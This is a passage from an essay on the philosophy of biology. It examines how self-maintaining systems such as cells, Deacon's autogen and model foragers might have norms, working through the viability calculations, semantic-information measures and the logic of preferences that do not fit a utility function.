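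Hinrichs and colleagues argue that dusty plasmas, clouds of charged grains in an ionised gas, have closure although they aren't alive. The grains normally repel one another, but the flow of gas particles onto them creates attractions that can bind them into helical strings. The strings in turn channel the flow, and they fall apart at once if it stops. In the laboratory, experimenters have to supply the voltage and the gas, so Hinrichs and colleagues place these plasmas somewhere between a passive structure and an organism. Even that may overstate their closure, because the strings are constraints but the flow is a process, which makes the plasma look more like a flame than like the triangle in the cell. If it does count as closure, a defender of the organisational account has to accept that the strings ought to hold together.

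### How close a system is to dying

Closure doesn't come in degrees. Suppose one cell has plenty of sugar and another has only enough for an hour. Both are maintaining themselves, so closure alone doesn't show that one is doing worse.

Ezequiel Di Paolo made a similar complaint about autopoiesis in 2005 and proposed adding adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect, to some degree, how close it is to the limit of its survival and where it is heading, so it can act before it reaches that limit. It doesn't need a concept of death to do this. A bacterium that compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a moment ago has a rough sign of whether its conditions are getting better or worse.

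Adaptivity helps explain degrees of success, but we shouldn't define failure by what the system detects. If a bacterium's sugar receptors stop working, it can no longer detect that it is heading for starvation, but it will still starve. We need to be able to count this bacterium as in trouble, and we can if the norm depends on what would keep the cell alive. Barandiaran and Egbert use what they call a normative field to calculate how much trouble a cell is in from its chemistry.

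López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, use related ideas in a general theory of agency. They think that researchers have confused four conditions:

| Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates its own constraints while matter passes through it |
| Goal-directedness | Maintains itself in ways that favour its remaining viable |
| Agency | Changes how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen |
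| Open-endedness | Remakes the variables and norms that determine what will count as viable |

López-Díaz and Gershenson start from a model of a system that builds and assembles itself, delete particular relations from it, and see what kind of organisation is left. They use the results to order kinds of organisation, though some can't be ranked against each other and the order isn't an evolutionary sequence. Time matters because constraints act, decay and get replaced at different speeds. For example, a cell has to make new enzymes before it loses too many old ones. They argue that a closed organisation working at several speeds has a primitive kind of anticipation.

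They consider persistence too weak a test of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably. They also criticise Moreno and Mossio for tending to treat agency as something that simply comes with life, and want theorists to state which experimental results would count against calling a system an agent. On their view a system can have a goal without being an agent, which seems right for a cell that repairs itself but can't anticipate anything. However, they define goal-directedness by viability, so they already take viability as the standard. Their theory would help us sort systems by how they stay viable, but it doesn't explain why they should stay viable.

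### Deacon's autogen

Thousands of kinds of molecule interact in a bacterium, so it is hard to tell which matter for norms. Since 2006 Terrence Deacon has been working on a much simpler case, the autogen. *Origins of biological teleology* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) describes it as a virus that doesn't need a host.

It has two catalysts, c and f, and its surroundings supply two raw materials, a and d. The reactions are

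a → c + n, with f as the catalyst

d → f + g, with c as the catalyst

Each catalyst therefore helps to make the other. The molecule n is only a by-product, but g molecules fit together into a closed shell, much as proteins form the shell of a virus. The g molecules are most plentiful where c and f are reacting, so the shell tends to form around some of the catalysts. Once it closes, the reactions stop and the autogen is inert.

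If the shell breaks where a and d are plentiful, the reactions start again. They produce more g, and a new shell forms. If the autogen breaks into several pieces that each contain both catalysts, each piece may form a complete autogen, so the process that repairs an autogen can also reproduce it.

We can see what the shell contributes with a rough calculation. Suppose there is one molecule of each catalyst, each catalyst molecule acts once per round, and nothing drifts away. The number of each catalyst doubles every round, and after r rounds the reactions have made

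2ʳ − 1 molecules of g

If a shell takes 60 of them, six rounds are enough, since they produce 63. Now suppose that a fraction l of the catalysts drifts away after each round. Their numbers change by a factor of

2 × (1 − l)

If 40 per cent drift away, the factor is 1.2 and the catalysts still increase. If 60 per cent drift away, the factor is 0.8, and the autogen will disappear unless a shell closes in time. So the reactions need a shell to keep the catalysts together, and the shell needs the reactions to supply its parts.

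García-Valdecasas and Deacon call this mutual dependence the hologenic constraint. It can outlast every molecule in the original autogen, and they regard it as the beneficiary of the repairs. They also use it to explain why a hurricane has no norm. A hurricane uses up the energy differences that drive it and so ends itself, whereas the autogen's shell closes before the reactions run out of raw materials, which preserves its ability to start again.

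The autogen was still a design in 2024. García-Valdecasas and Deacon call it a "molecular thought experiment" and a proof of principle, though they say that chemists could test it. Virus shells assemble themselves, and sets of molecules can catalyse one another's production, but an autogen needs a single set of reactions that does both. The model shows in some detail how simple chemistry might repair itself, but a working autogen would not settle whether it *ought* to repair itself.

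The autogen also fits the original argument awkwardly. A closed autogen is inactive until something damages it, so unlike a bacterium, it doesn't exist through its own activity from moment to moment. But some ordinary materials also repair damage. If you scratch aluminium, the exposed metal reacts with oxygen to form a new oxide layer, which seals the surface and stops the reaction. We don't usually think the aluminium has succeeded at anything. The best reply is that the autogen makes more of its own catalysts, whereas aluminium doesn't replace the metal it uses for repairs. This is a real difference, but it means the norm can't come from self-repair alone.

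### Who benefits?

García-Valdecasas prefers Deacon's theory because he thinks its rivals would attribute purposes to some ordinary chemical reactions. Three molecules could form a cycle in which A catalyses the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The molecules produce one another, as the parts of an autopoietic system do, but nobody would say the reactions have a purpose.

Maturana and Varela had already excluded such sets, because their reactions are confined by a container that they don't make. García-Valdecasas finds this arbitrary, since Varela also said that organisation, not material, makes something alive. But a boundary can be part of an organisation, because a membrane or shell slows the loss of molecules whatever it is made of. The calculation for the autogen shows how much can depend on slowing that loss.

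The example is a bigger problem for closure of constraints. Catalysts are constraints, because the reactions they speed up don't consume them, and each of these three depends on another, just as the ribosomes, enzymes and membrane do. A defender of closure can either accept that a test tube of these molecules has a very simple norm or add a requirement, such as a boundary that the system makes for itself or Di Paolo's adaptivity. Adding a requirement seems better, but it means that closure isn't sufficient for norms.

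The other charge is that these theories don't identify a beneficiary. When A, B and C react, the new molecules of A are not the old ones, so the old ones gain nothing. García-Valdecasas doesn't accept the type of molecule or the set as the beneficiary, because he regards both as abstractions. He also doubts that a network of constraints is an individual unless a higher-order constraint holds it together. Without a beneficiary, he argues, we can't work out what something is for from what it makes possible, since a heart makes heart attacks possible but isn't for having them.

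The organisational account can deal with the heart attack. Pumping helps maintain the body that maintains the heart, and heart attacks don't, so only pumping belongs to the loop. Moreno and Mossio can also say who benefits, because they suggest that closure defines the biological individual. On their view, the individual is whatever the loop includes, and it benefits from whatever keeps the loop going.

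The autogen may have the same problem. García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe the hologenic constraint as "neither chemical nor molecular", because it is a relation between processes. If a set of molecules is too abstract to benefit from anything, such a relation seems too abstract as well. They reply that the relation always exists in some particular group of molecules, but this is also true of the set of A, B and C.

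García-Valdecasas also considers whether his account is circular, since he explains norms by benefit and benefit itself sounds like a norm. He answers that we can define the self by its physical dispositions to repair and regulate itself, and the target as the state in which those dispositions continue. This avoids the circle, but "benefit" then means only helping those dispositions continue, and we still need a reason to say that they should continue.

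His definition of an autogen's success does not depend on maximisation. He does say that storms and similar systems produce entropy as fast as possible, but he uses this principle to describe the lifeless processes that an autogen has to restrain. Without it, we can still say that the shell and the catalysts depend on each other, so the definition passes the test of independence.

### From "needed" to "should"

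Critics of the organisational account have also attacked the fourth step directly. They point out that we don't accept similar reasoning about the weather:

There would be no rain if the sun didn't warm the sea.

Therefore the sun ought to warm the sea.

In a cell, there would be no enzymes without ribosomes, and eventually no ribosomes without enzymes. But these are both causal facts, and if one such fact doesn't imply that anything ought to happen, it is unclear why two should, even if they form a loop. The loop shows that the cell produces the conditions for its own existence, which we can describe without using the word "ought".

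Justin Garson's example of a panic attack illustrates the same difficulty. A racing heart frightens someone and her fear keeps it racing, yet we don't think her heart ought to race so that the panic can continue. A defender of the self-maintenance account can reply that the attack doesn't produce the heart or the brain on which it depends. This is a good reason not to treat the attack as an organism, but it doesn't explain how a loop that does produce its parts creates an obligation.

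The critics consider several ways of understanding the claim that a system would "cease to exist". It could mean that nothing would produce the part, that the part wouldn't last, or that the whole organism wouldn't last. These are all causal claims. It could also mean that we can't conceive of the part without the whole, as we can't conceive of a wife without a spouse. But that is a rule about how to use concepts, and it isn't specific to the parts of organisms.

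One way to complete the argument is to add the premise that it is good for living things to exist. The philosopher Peter McLaughlin accepts a premise of this kind. The conclusion then follows more easily, but we have to explain why the tapeworm's existence is good, which is no easier than explaining why it should hold on to the gut.

The other way is to treat the fourth step as a claim about what "should" means, not as a deduction. A defender can propose that when biologists say what a self-maintaining system should do, they mean what it must do to keep itself going. Millikan defended her definition of function in a similar way. The defender still has to explain why "should" refers to this conditional about self-maintenance and not to one about the planet's speed.

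Survival is a less arbitrary standard for a bacterium than staying in orbit is for a planet, because all of a bacterium's activities depend on its continuing to exist, and it continues to exist only because of some of them. A bacterium that doesn't feed will eventually be unable to feed, swim or do anything else, whereas a planet that left its orbit would still be a planet. By this definition, there is no further answer to why the bacterium should survive, unless the person asking wants a moral reason or somebody's purpose.

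The definition has trouble with parts that an organism can live without. A person can survive for decades with an eye that doesn't see, but we would still say that the eye has failed. Defenders reply that an organism can maintain itself in several ways, which they call regimes, and that sight contributes to only some of them. But someone who has been blind from birth maintains herself without sight, so to say that her eyes have failed, we need a reason to judge them by a regime she has never been in. The reason could be that most people can see, but then the norm is an average, or that her ancestors' eyes spread because they could see, but that is the selected-effects definition.

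### Salmon that die to spawn

Pacific salmon stop eating when they swim upriver to breed, and die soon after spawning. If a salmon should do whatever keeps it alive, it is hard to explain why it should make this journey. It is also hard to explain what its ovaries are for, or why biologists would say they had failed if they produced no eggs, because a fish can live without producing any.

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno responded to this problem in 2011 by treating the self-maintaining organisation as one that can span generations. A salmon's ovaries help to produce a daughter with ovaries of her own, so parent and offspring together maintain an organisation that includes ovaries. On this view, spawning is self-maintenance because it helps to maintain this organisation, which extends beyond the individual fish.

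However, the arrows no longer form a loop between particular things. The mother's ovaries help to produce the daughter's, but the daughter's do nothing for the mother's, which no longer exist. The loop closes only if we count both pairs of ovaries as the same constraint because they are of the same type. García-Valdecasas objected to counting this way in the case of A, B and C, where new molecules replace old ones of the same type. A cell also replaces its molecules, but gradually, while the rest of the cell carries on, whereas no part of the mother's body needs to survive except what was in the egg.

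García-Valdecasas and Deacon could reply that the beneficiary is the pattern that continues across generations, not the individual body. In the autogen, the hologenic constraint passes without a break from one generation to the next, and perhaps something similar passes from the salmon into her eggs, in which case her death isn't a failure. But then we couldn't explain why a bear has failed if she starves after her cubs have grown up and left, since the pattern continues in them. We wanted a definition on which a starving animal is failing, whether or not it has descendants.

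A defender could instead accept separate norms for the individual and the lineage. The bear fails by the individual's norm when she starves. The salmon also fails by that norm when she spawns, but she succeeds by the lineage's norm. This view is consistent, and it explains how a mule can be in perfect health even though it can't continue a lineage. But it doesn't settle what the salmon should do at the mouth of the river, where she can satisfy only one of the two norms.

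## Calculating a norm for a simple cell

Barandiaran and Egbert use a cell's chemistry to calculate a norm that comes in degrees, which measures how much worse off a cell with an hour's food is than one with plenty. Their model has only two variables, so we can check most of it by hand.

### When the cell lives and when it dies

Let F be the concentration of food and A that of the chemicals that make up the cell's metabolism. Two molecules of A can turn one of food into a third A, and the reaction also runs backwards. With decay included,

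dA/dt = −k_b A³/6 + k_f F A²/2 − k_d A

The first term is the backward reaction, the second is growth and the third is decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set k_b to 0.45 and the other two constants to 1, which gives

dA/dt = A × (−0.075A² + 0.5FA − 1)

A stays constant when either factor is zero. So A = 0 is always an equilibrium, and any others solve 0.075A² − 0.5FA + 1 = 0:

A = [0.5F ± √(0.25F² − 0.3)] / 0.15

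At F = 1.4 the square root is about 0.436, so the other equilibria are at A ≈ 1.76 and A ≈ 7.57. To find which are stable, we can check the rate of change around them. It is −0.375 at A = 1, about +3.1 at A = 5, and −15 at A = 10. A cell that starts anywhere above 1.76 therefore ends up at 7.57, and a cell that starts below 1.76 shrinks to A = 0.

If 0.25F² is less than 0.3, the square root is not real, and A = 0 is the only equilibrium. This happens when F is below √1.2, or about 1.095. A cell whose food stays that low will die, however much A it has.

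Barandiaran and Egbert use these results to divide the states in which the cell is alive. The cell is in the viable region if it will stay alive without a change in F, and in the precarious region if it will die unless F changes. A cell with A = 4 is viable at F = 1.4 and precarious at F = 1.0. In this model, the limit of viability lies where the cell stops making A as fast as it loses it, which can be long before it disintegrates. Earlier models usually put the limit where a cell falls apart, for example where its membrane bursts.

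The terminal region contains the states in which the cell is still alive but no change in F can save it. This region exists only if something limits F. By solving the equilibrium equation for F instead of A, we get

F = 2/A + 0.15A

This is finite for any A above zero, so with unlimited food we could rescue a cell that had almost no A left. But a membrane limits how much food can enter. At F = 2, the unstable equilibrium is at A = 1.09, so if F could never go above 2, we couldn't rescue any cell with A below 1.09.

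### How much the cell needs

The normative field gives, for each precarious state, the smallest change in conditions that would bring the cell back to viability. The easiest version to calculate is a sudden rise in food. Suppose F is 1.0 and then jumps to a new level and stays there:

| A | Lowest F at which the cell survives | Sudden rise needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.095 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 1.095 | 0.095 |
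| 3 | 1.117 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 1.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 2.150 | 1.150 |

If A is above 3.65, where the two living equilibria merge, the cell only needs F to reach the threshold of 1.095. If A is below 3.65, the cell needs F to be slightly more than 2/A + 0.15A. So a cell with A = 2 needs about three times as large a rise in F as a cell with A = 4. The reactions determine how large a rise each cell needs, so we didn't have to rank the two cells ourselves.

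In Barandiaran and Egbert's own definition, F starts rising now at a constant rate, and the field gives the lowest rate that gets the cell into the viable region before it becomes terminal. If we solve the equation numerically, starting from F = 1.0 with no ceiling on F, the cell with A = 4 needs a rise of a little under 0.03 per unit of time, and the cell with A = 2 needs about 0.24. A steady rise takes time, and the cell with A = 2 has less time before it becomes terminal. For the same reason, a cell with A = 10 needs a slower rise than one with A = 4, although both need the same sudden rise.

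In 2025 Barandiaran gave a reason for preferring the steady rise. An animal that hasn't eaten for a while doesn't have to eat everything it needs at once. But if it could always make up the shortfall later in one go, we couldn't say it was doing anything wrong until the last instant before starvation became inevitable. If we ask how fast it must start eating now, we can say whether it is doing something wrong at every moment before that.

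### Three swimming cells

So far the cell has stayed still while its food changed. Barandiaran and Egbert next let it run and tumble like *E. coli*, with some random error in how it senses whether the food is increasing. They released three cells at different distances from the spot with the most food and followed them for five units of time.

The first cell died. It moved slightly away from the food at the start, and by the time it turned towards the food, A had fallen to about 2 and it couldn't climb fast enough. The second cell started in the precarious region, moved towards the food, wandered off, turned back and became viable. It then strayed out of the viable region and returned. The third cell stayed alive without such trouble.

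Barandiaran and Egbert define a cell as following the norm when the effect of its behaviour correlates positively with the normative field. In this model, that means raising F when the cell needs more food. The first cell was therefore following the norm when it died, and the second survived despite making two mistakes. The definition is useful because it lets us judge a cell's behaviour separately from what happens to the cell.

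We can see how a cell could do everything right and still die by removing the randomness, as Barandiaran and Egbert also did. Suppose the food at distance x from the richest spot is F = 2e^(−x²), and the cell always swims straight there at a speed of 0.1x. Its food then increases at the rate

dF/dt = 0.2 × F × ln(2/F)

At F = 1.0 this is about 0.139 per unit of time, and never more than 0.147. The cell with A = 4 needs less than 0.03, so it survives. The cell with A = 2 needs 0.24, so it dies even though it never takes a wrong turn.

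Barandiaran and Egbert call the first of these states adaptive, because the cell is precarious but can save itself by swimming. They call the second futile. A futile state isn't necessarily terminal, since a fast enough swimmer could have survived from the same starting point. Whether a state is futile depends on how the cell swims and how the food is laid out, whereas the limits that make a state terminal are properties of the cell itself.

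Oddly, the field is zero throughout the viable region, so a well-fed cell that swims directly away from its food makes no mistake until it crosses into the precarious region, even if it is certain to cross. Barandiaran accepts this for the parts of an organism as well, saying that the processes that take in food need not be failing if the supply drops while the organism is still viable. This is reasonable if norms are about what a cell must do, but we might also want to say that it should keep away from the edge of the viable region.

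The swimming cell also responds only to F and not to A, so it would swim the same way whether it was starving or full. Barandiaran and Egbert say that such a cell follows its norms blindly. This works in their model, where more food is always better, but less well for real *E. coli* when they swim towards a chemical they can't digest. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest making the cell's movements depend on A, and cite experiments in which several species of bacteria adjust their swimming to their metabolism.

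But the norm applies even to a blind cell. It is a fact about what would happen to the cell under various conditions, and Barandiaran and Egbert don't think it has any causal effect of its own. Under Bauer's definition, the flatworm lost its norm when its light sensors were broken. If the model cell lost its ability to swim, however, it would still need as much food as before.

### Parts that fail

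Barandiaran later extended the definition from whole cells to their parts. We hold fixed something that a part controls, such as heart rate or the amount of food a membrane lets in, and work out what the rest of the organism would do. We then find the smallest steady change in the part's contribution that would keep the organism alive.

He distinguishes three kinds of failure, which the cell with A = 2 can illustrate. Its food must rise by 0.24 per unit of time. Swimming that raises F by 0.14 is subfunctional, because it helps but not enough. Swimming that takes the cell away from the food, or in random directions, is malfunctional. If the cell doesn't swim, or swims without any effect on F, the swimming is nonfunctional. An idle part is only failing if the organism needs it to do something, so a viable cell that isn't swimming has nothing wrong with it.

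He also changed the aim of the field from reaching the viable region to avoiding death, because some organisms may have no viable region. The model cell shows how this could happen. Its stable living equilibrium is never below A = 3.65. If the cell burst whenever A reached 3.5, it would either starve or burst at any fixed level of food, unless it balanced exactly on the unstable equilibrium. It could survive only by alternating between too much food and too little. Barandiaran thinks such constant regulation is normal in living things.

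His proposal competes with an account of malfunction by Saborido, Moreno and Mossio, which needs two orders of norms. In their account, parts satisfy first-order norms by contributing to the organism's present way of maintaining itself. A part malfunctions if a regulatory mechanism acts to switch the organism to a different way of maintaining itself and the part doesn't adjust. For example, when an animal is in danger, its nervous system prepares it to run and its heart pumps harder. A coronary artery that can't widen enough for the extra blood is malfunctioning.

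Barandiaran objects that this leaves out ordinary cases. If the artery has narrowed so much that it slowly harms the animal even at rest, it isn't failing to follow any change of regime, so on the two-order account it isn't malfunctioning. If the artery is healthy but the nervous system doesn't react to the danger, then on this account the nervous system isn't malfunctioning either, unless some higher mechanism was supposed to regulate it. The account also can't distinguish an artery that failed to respond from a nervous system that failed to signal properly.

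He traces these problems to the assumption that a part either performs its function or doesn't, so Saborido, Moreno and Mossio had to look for degrees of failure elsewhere. But hearts speed up and slow down gradually, and most hormones and enzymes also work by degrees. If the first-order norm can be a matter of degree, we don't need a second order to explain malfunction. This seems right, and a narrowed artery in a resting animal is a strong counterexample.

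Deciding which part is at fault is harder. If a cell isn't getting enough food, the problem could be its membrane or its swimming. Barandiaran suggests varying each part within its feasible range in a simulation, to see whether that change alone would meet the cell's need. We can then trace the fault further back. For example, the membrane's channels might be blocked because the cell lacks an enzyme that clears them.

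However, the answer depends on what "feasible" means. A membrane with half its channels missing may be letting in as much as it can. If we use the damaged membrane's range, we attribute the failure to the swimming. If we use a healthy membrane's range, we need to know what a healthy membrane is like, which is part of what the definition was supposed to tell us. Barandiaran says the problem of attributing a failure to a part is still open.

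Another problem is that one part can make up for another's failure. When someone loses the use of a kidney, the other grows and filters more blood, so there may be no shortfall for years. Barandiaran replies that the extra work gradually scars the remaining kidney, so the failure reduces the body's viability in the long run. This reply works for the kidney, but not for the eye that has never seen, if its owner lives as long and as safely as anyone else.

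### Scrambling what a system knows

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) ask which correlations between a system and its surroundings help the system to keep existing. A bird's memory of where it hid its food is correlated with where the food is. If we moved many of these birds to random forests, their memories would no longer match their surroundings, and more of them would starve within a year. Moving rocks between fields would hardly change how many crumble, and moving a hurricane to another patch of warm sea would hardly change its chance of lasting another hour.

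To measure the difference, they need a viability function V, which gives the system's "degree of existence". The value of the information is then

V after time τ with the correlations intact − V after time τ with them scrambled

They also partially scramble the correlations to find the least information the system could have without any loss of viability. They call this amount the system's semantic information.

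In their example, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle one. It knows where the food is, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. It can eat any food within one place of itself, so it doesn't matter to the agent which of the three middle places the food is in. What matters is whether the food is at the left end, in the middle or at the right end, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2:

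−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 1.37 bits

So 1.37 of the 2.32 bits are semantic information. After five steps, the value of the information is 22.1 bits. For another agent that has the same information but moves away from the food, the value is −13.7 bits. Information can therefore be bad for a system, which is how the theory allows for mistakes.

Values such as 22.1 bits come from Kolchinsky and Wolpert's choice of viability function. They use the negative of the Shannon entropy, which measures how widely the system's probability is spread over its possible states:

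V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over all states x of the system at time τ

Their reason is that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a living thing's atoms are alive. If the probability is spread widely, little of it can fall on those arrangements, so staying alive requires low entropy. In the example, they assign the dead agent 100 bits of entropy because there are many more ways to be dead than alive. Under the model's rules, about a quarter of the scrambled agents starve, which accounts for most of the 22.1 bits. If they had assigned death 50 bits, the same behaviour would have made roughly half as much difference.

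Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy is not sufficient for life. A frozen bacterium has less entropy than a warm, living one, but it isn't doing better. This V is also the negative of average surprisal, which did not change when the patient in pain was treated.

One alternative they consider is the probability that the system is in a set of viable states, but then someone has to specify the set, which is extremely hard for a real bacterium. Another is the work we could extract by letting the system run down to equilibrium. This measure is undefined for many open systems, because a system in contact with both a hot and a cold body has no equilibrium state.

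### Is viability a utility function?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system", and that this sounds like the problem with utility functions. They give three reasons for thinking it is different. A viability function has to be defined for every physical system, whereas utility functions usually apply to particular situations. A system nearly always has to exist to achieve anything else, so viability is part of almost every utility function. And it may be possible to derive viability objectively, for example from the states the system and its surroundings settle into.

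The first reason shows that viability is general, but a very general utility function would still be a utility function. The second is true of most goals, though a salmon on its way to spawn and a person who dies for a cause both give up their survival for something that matters to them. The third reason is the best, because if we could derive viability from the dynamics, the scientist wouldn't have to supply it. Barandiaran and Egbert partly do this by solving for the equilibria to find the edge of the viable region.

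Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a simulated forager and described its viability as "endogenously defined". Kolchinsky co-wrote the paper, so this is a change from the 2018 admission. The forager burns fuel at a constant rate, detects food within a distance R, and collects any food it passes within a smaller distance r. Sowinski and colleagues measured its viability by its expected lifetime. They added noise to its sense of direction and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels.

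A little noise hardly affected how long the forager lived, but beyond a certain level it began to miss its food and died much sooner. That level depends only on the two distances, r and R. If r is half of R, the forager can be wrong by up to 30 degrees in either direction and still pass close enough to the most distant food it detects. Its direction must then lie within one sixth of a circle, which takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits to specify, and more precise information is almost useless.

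The threshold stayed in the same place when Sowinski and colleagues used the median lifetime instead of the average, and when the forager searched in three other ways. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one exact choice of viability function. But in every case Sowinski and colleagues chose to count a longer life as better, and they note that "system existence" could be defined in other ways.

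Later work on molecular communication has applied the theory to bacteria and medicine. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) summarises a talk by Maurizio Magarini on models of bacteria that swim towards food. In these models, a bacterium can survive as well as possible with less than all the information it could get about its surroundings. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) widens the definition to include the information that a system needs "to achieve its goal or maintain its existence". That may be useful for engineers, who already know what the drug is for, but a theory that assumes a goal can't explain what having a goal is.

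### What the analyst still has to choose

Barandiaran and Egbert's definition doesn't depend on utility or free energy. The word "minimal" in it refers to the smallest sufficient rise in food, which the analyst works out. The definition doesn't say that the cell minimises anything. Without the word "minimal", we could still say which states are viable and which are precarious, and would lose only the ability to say how bad a precarious state is.

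Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory depends more on its viability function, because without one we can't use it to distinguish helpful information from harmful. If viability is the probability of being in a set of living states, we can state the norm using the set alone, as we do with a range of acceptable temperatures for a room, but we then have to get the set from somewhere else.

Both approaches leave several choices to the analyst, including which outcome counts as failure. At F = 1.4, the equation for the model cell has two stable equilibria, A = 7.57 (alive) and A = 0 (dead), and the mathematics doesn't determine which one is success. If we counted survival as failure, we could calculate a normative field for dying, which would give the smallest fall in food that kills the cell. A marble on a tray with two hollows would have a similar diagram. The reason for preferring one equilibrium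 has to come from the argument that self-maintaining systems should maintain themselves.

The analyst also decides when the cell counts as dead. When A is very small, it shrinks in proportion to its size, so in the equation it approaches zero but never reaches it. Barandiaran accepts that a real cell would probably die well before A got that low. If its membrane failed at A = 2.5, a cell with A = 2 and F = 1.4, which is viable in the original model, would already be dead.

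McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, treat death as an event that happens when a system crosses such a boundary. They look for states where the system touches the boundary but recovers without crossing it, and trace its path backwards in time from there. The resulting curves or surfaces help to separate the starting points that lead to death from those that don't, without simulating them all. The method also works for several organisms at once, where one cell's death can decide whether another survives. But whoever builds the model has to supply the rule that labels each state as alive or dead.

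We must also choose how to compare the sizes of different changes. The cell with A = 4 and F = 1.0 would survive if F rose by 0.095, or if F stayed the same and the decay rate k_d fell by 0.167, from 1 to 0.833. The rise in food is the smaller number, but it would be 0.95, the larger number, if we measured food in units a tenth of the size. Barandiaran avoids the comparison by considering one parameter at a time, so the norm for food gives the rise that the cell needs if nothing else changes. To say which change the cell *should* make, we would need to know how much extra food is equivalent to a given reduction in decay. If we used a cost function to decide this, the cell's norm would be to minimise that function.

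Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measures also depend on the timescale. Scrambling a bird's memory of its food stores could kill it within a year but would make no difference within a minute. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that scientists could choose the timescale, starting conditions and system boundary that make semantic information, or its value, as large as possible. This brings optimisation back, but as a way of finding systems worth studying, not as something the bird is trying to do. This method would still need defending, because the right timescale for judging a bird isn't obviously the one on which its memory matters most.

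Replacing survival with growth brings optimisation back more directly. Barandiaran notes that models of metabolism commonly assume that a cell maximises its biomass, and he treats this as roughly equivalent to avoiding decay. But the two are very different in his framework. The model cell settles at A = 7.57 when F is 1.4 and at about 12.2 when F is 2. If the cell ought to maximise its biomass, it would be falling short at F = 1.4, but its normative field there is zero because it already has what it needs to stay alive.

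## From norms to wants and preferences

The model cell with A = 2 needs its food to rise by 0.24 per unit of time. This need is a fact about its chemistry, so the cell would have it even if it couldn't sense anything or do one thing rather than another. A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C even if he has never heard of it, and he may prefer salt beef to limes. The rats that craved the electrified rod, by contrast, wanted something they didn't need. So a system can have a norm without wanting anything, and an animal can want something that goes against its own norms.

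We could rank the cell's states by how much extra food each one requires, and say that the cell is better off in some than in others. Such a ranking can have the same formal structure as a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that philosophers often use the logic of preference for objective comparisons too. But a preference is somebody's evaluation, and nothing in the model cell evaluates its states, so the ranking describes what is better for the cell rather than what it prefers.

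### Preferences without a utility function

A preference relates two options for a particular system. By definition, a system that prefers X to Y doesn't also prefer Y to X, and isn't indifferent between them. None of this requires numbers. A utility function u represents the preferences only if

the system prefers X to Y exactly when u(X) > u(Y)

Suppose a traveller is considering three holidays:

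A: a week by the sea, with breakfast

A⁻: the same week without breakfast

B: a week in the mountains

She prefers A to A⁻, but has no preference between B and either of them. If a utility function u represented her preferences, neither u(A) nor u(B) could be higher, so they would be equal. For the same reason, u(B) would equal u(A⁻). Then u(A) would equal u(A⁻), but u(A) has to be higher because she prefers A to A⁻, so no utility function can represent her preferences.

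Suppose someone has no preference between a trip to the sea and a trip to the mountains, and still has none when the sea trip no longer includes breakfast. If she were exactly indifferent between the two, losing breakfast should be enough to make her choose the mountains. Since it isn't, we might conclude that her preferences are incomplete. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that this kind of argument works only if we already have a reason to give up completeness rather than transitivity. We could say instead that she is indifferent between the mountains and the sea, whether or not the sea trip includes breakfast, and that indifference isn't transitive. For example, nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but a thousand extra grains make a difference.

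We can test this alternative by supposing that she prefers one holiday to another only when their numbers differ by more than 1. Then u(A) = 1.5, u(B) = 0.75 and u(A⁻) = 0 fit her preferences. We can then add A⁻⁻, the same week by the sea with no breakfast and a room above a nightclub. If she prefers A⁻ to A⁻⁻ but still has no preference between B and any of the seaside holidays, no numbers can fit her preferences, because the numbers for A and A⁻⁻ would have to differ by more than 2 while the number for B was within 1 of both.

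Two utility functions together can represent her preferences. Both give 3, 2 and 1 to the seaside holidays, but one gives the mountains 0 and the other 4. She prefers one holiday to another when both functions give it a higher number. However, we had to know her preferences before we could choose the functions.

No utility function fits a cycle of preferences either, unless we treat an option as a different one whenever its rival changes. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Suppose she likes shiny balls, but can see a difference in shine only if it is greater than 1:

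| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Box 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 |

All three boxes have the same total shine. But when she compares boxes 1 and 2, she sees a difference only between the red balls, so she prefers box 1. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green balls, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue balls.

People with cyclic preferences can lose money. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. A dealer can give her C for A, B for C, and A for B. She ends up with the stamp she started with, thirty cents poorer. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that a system with incomplete preferences is also at a disadvantage, because it could do better, even by those preferences, if it committed itself to more complete ones. For example, if the traveller has booked A⁻ and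 refuses every swap between holidays she can't compare, she will refuse B, even if she could then swap B for A. A critic replied that the argument considers only one rule for making decisions with incomplete preferences. The traveller could use a different rule and plan both swaps together.

These arguments are about whether a system would be better off with other preferences. They can't show that it lacks the preferences it seems to have, since the collector loses money because her preferences are cyclic. Donald Davidson made the stronger claim that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means, just as it is part of what "longer" means. But each choice between the boxes of ornaments seems to express an ordinary preference for the shinier ball, and it would be odd to say that the first two choices stop expressing preferences when she makes the third. Davidson's claim also doesn't rule out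 incomplete preferences, which can be transitive.

### Telling a choice from a movement

Suppose a river reaches a boulder and flows to the left of it. We can't say it preferred the left, because we have no reason to think going right was an option for it. So a preference relation needs options, and we need a way to tell choosing one of them from merely moving.

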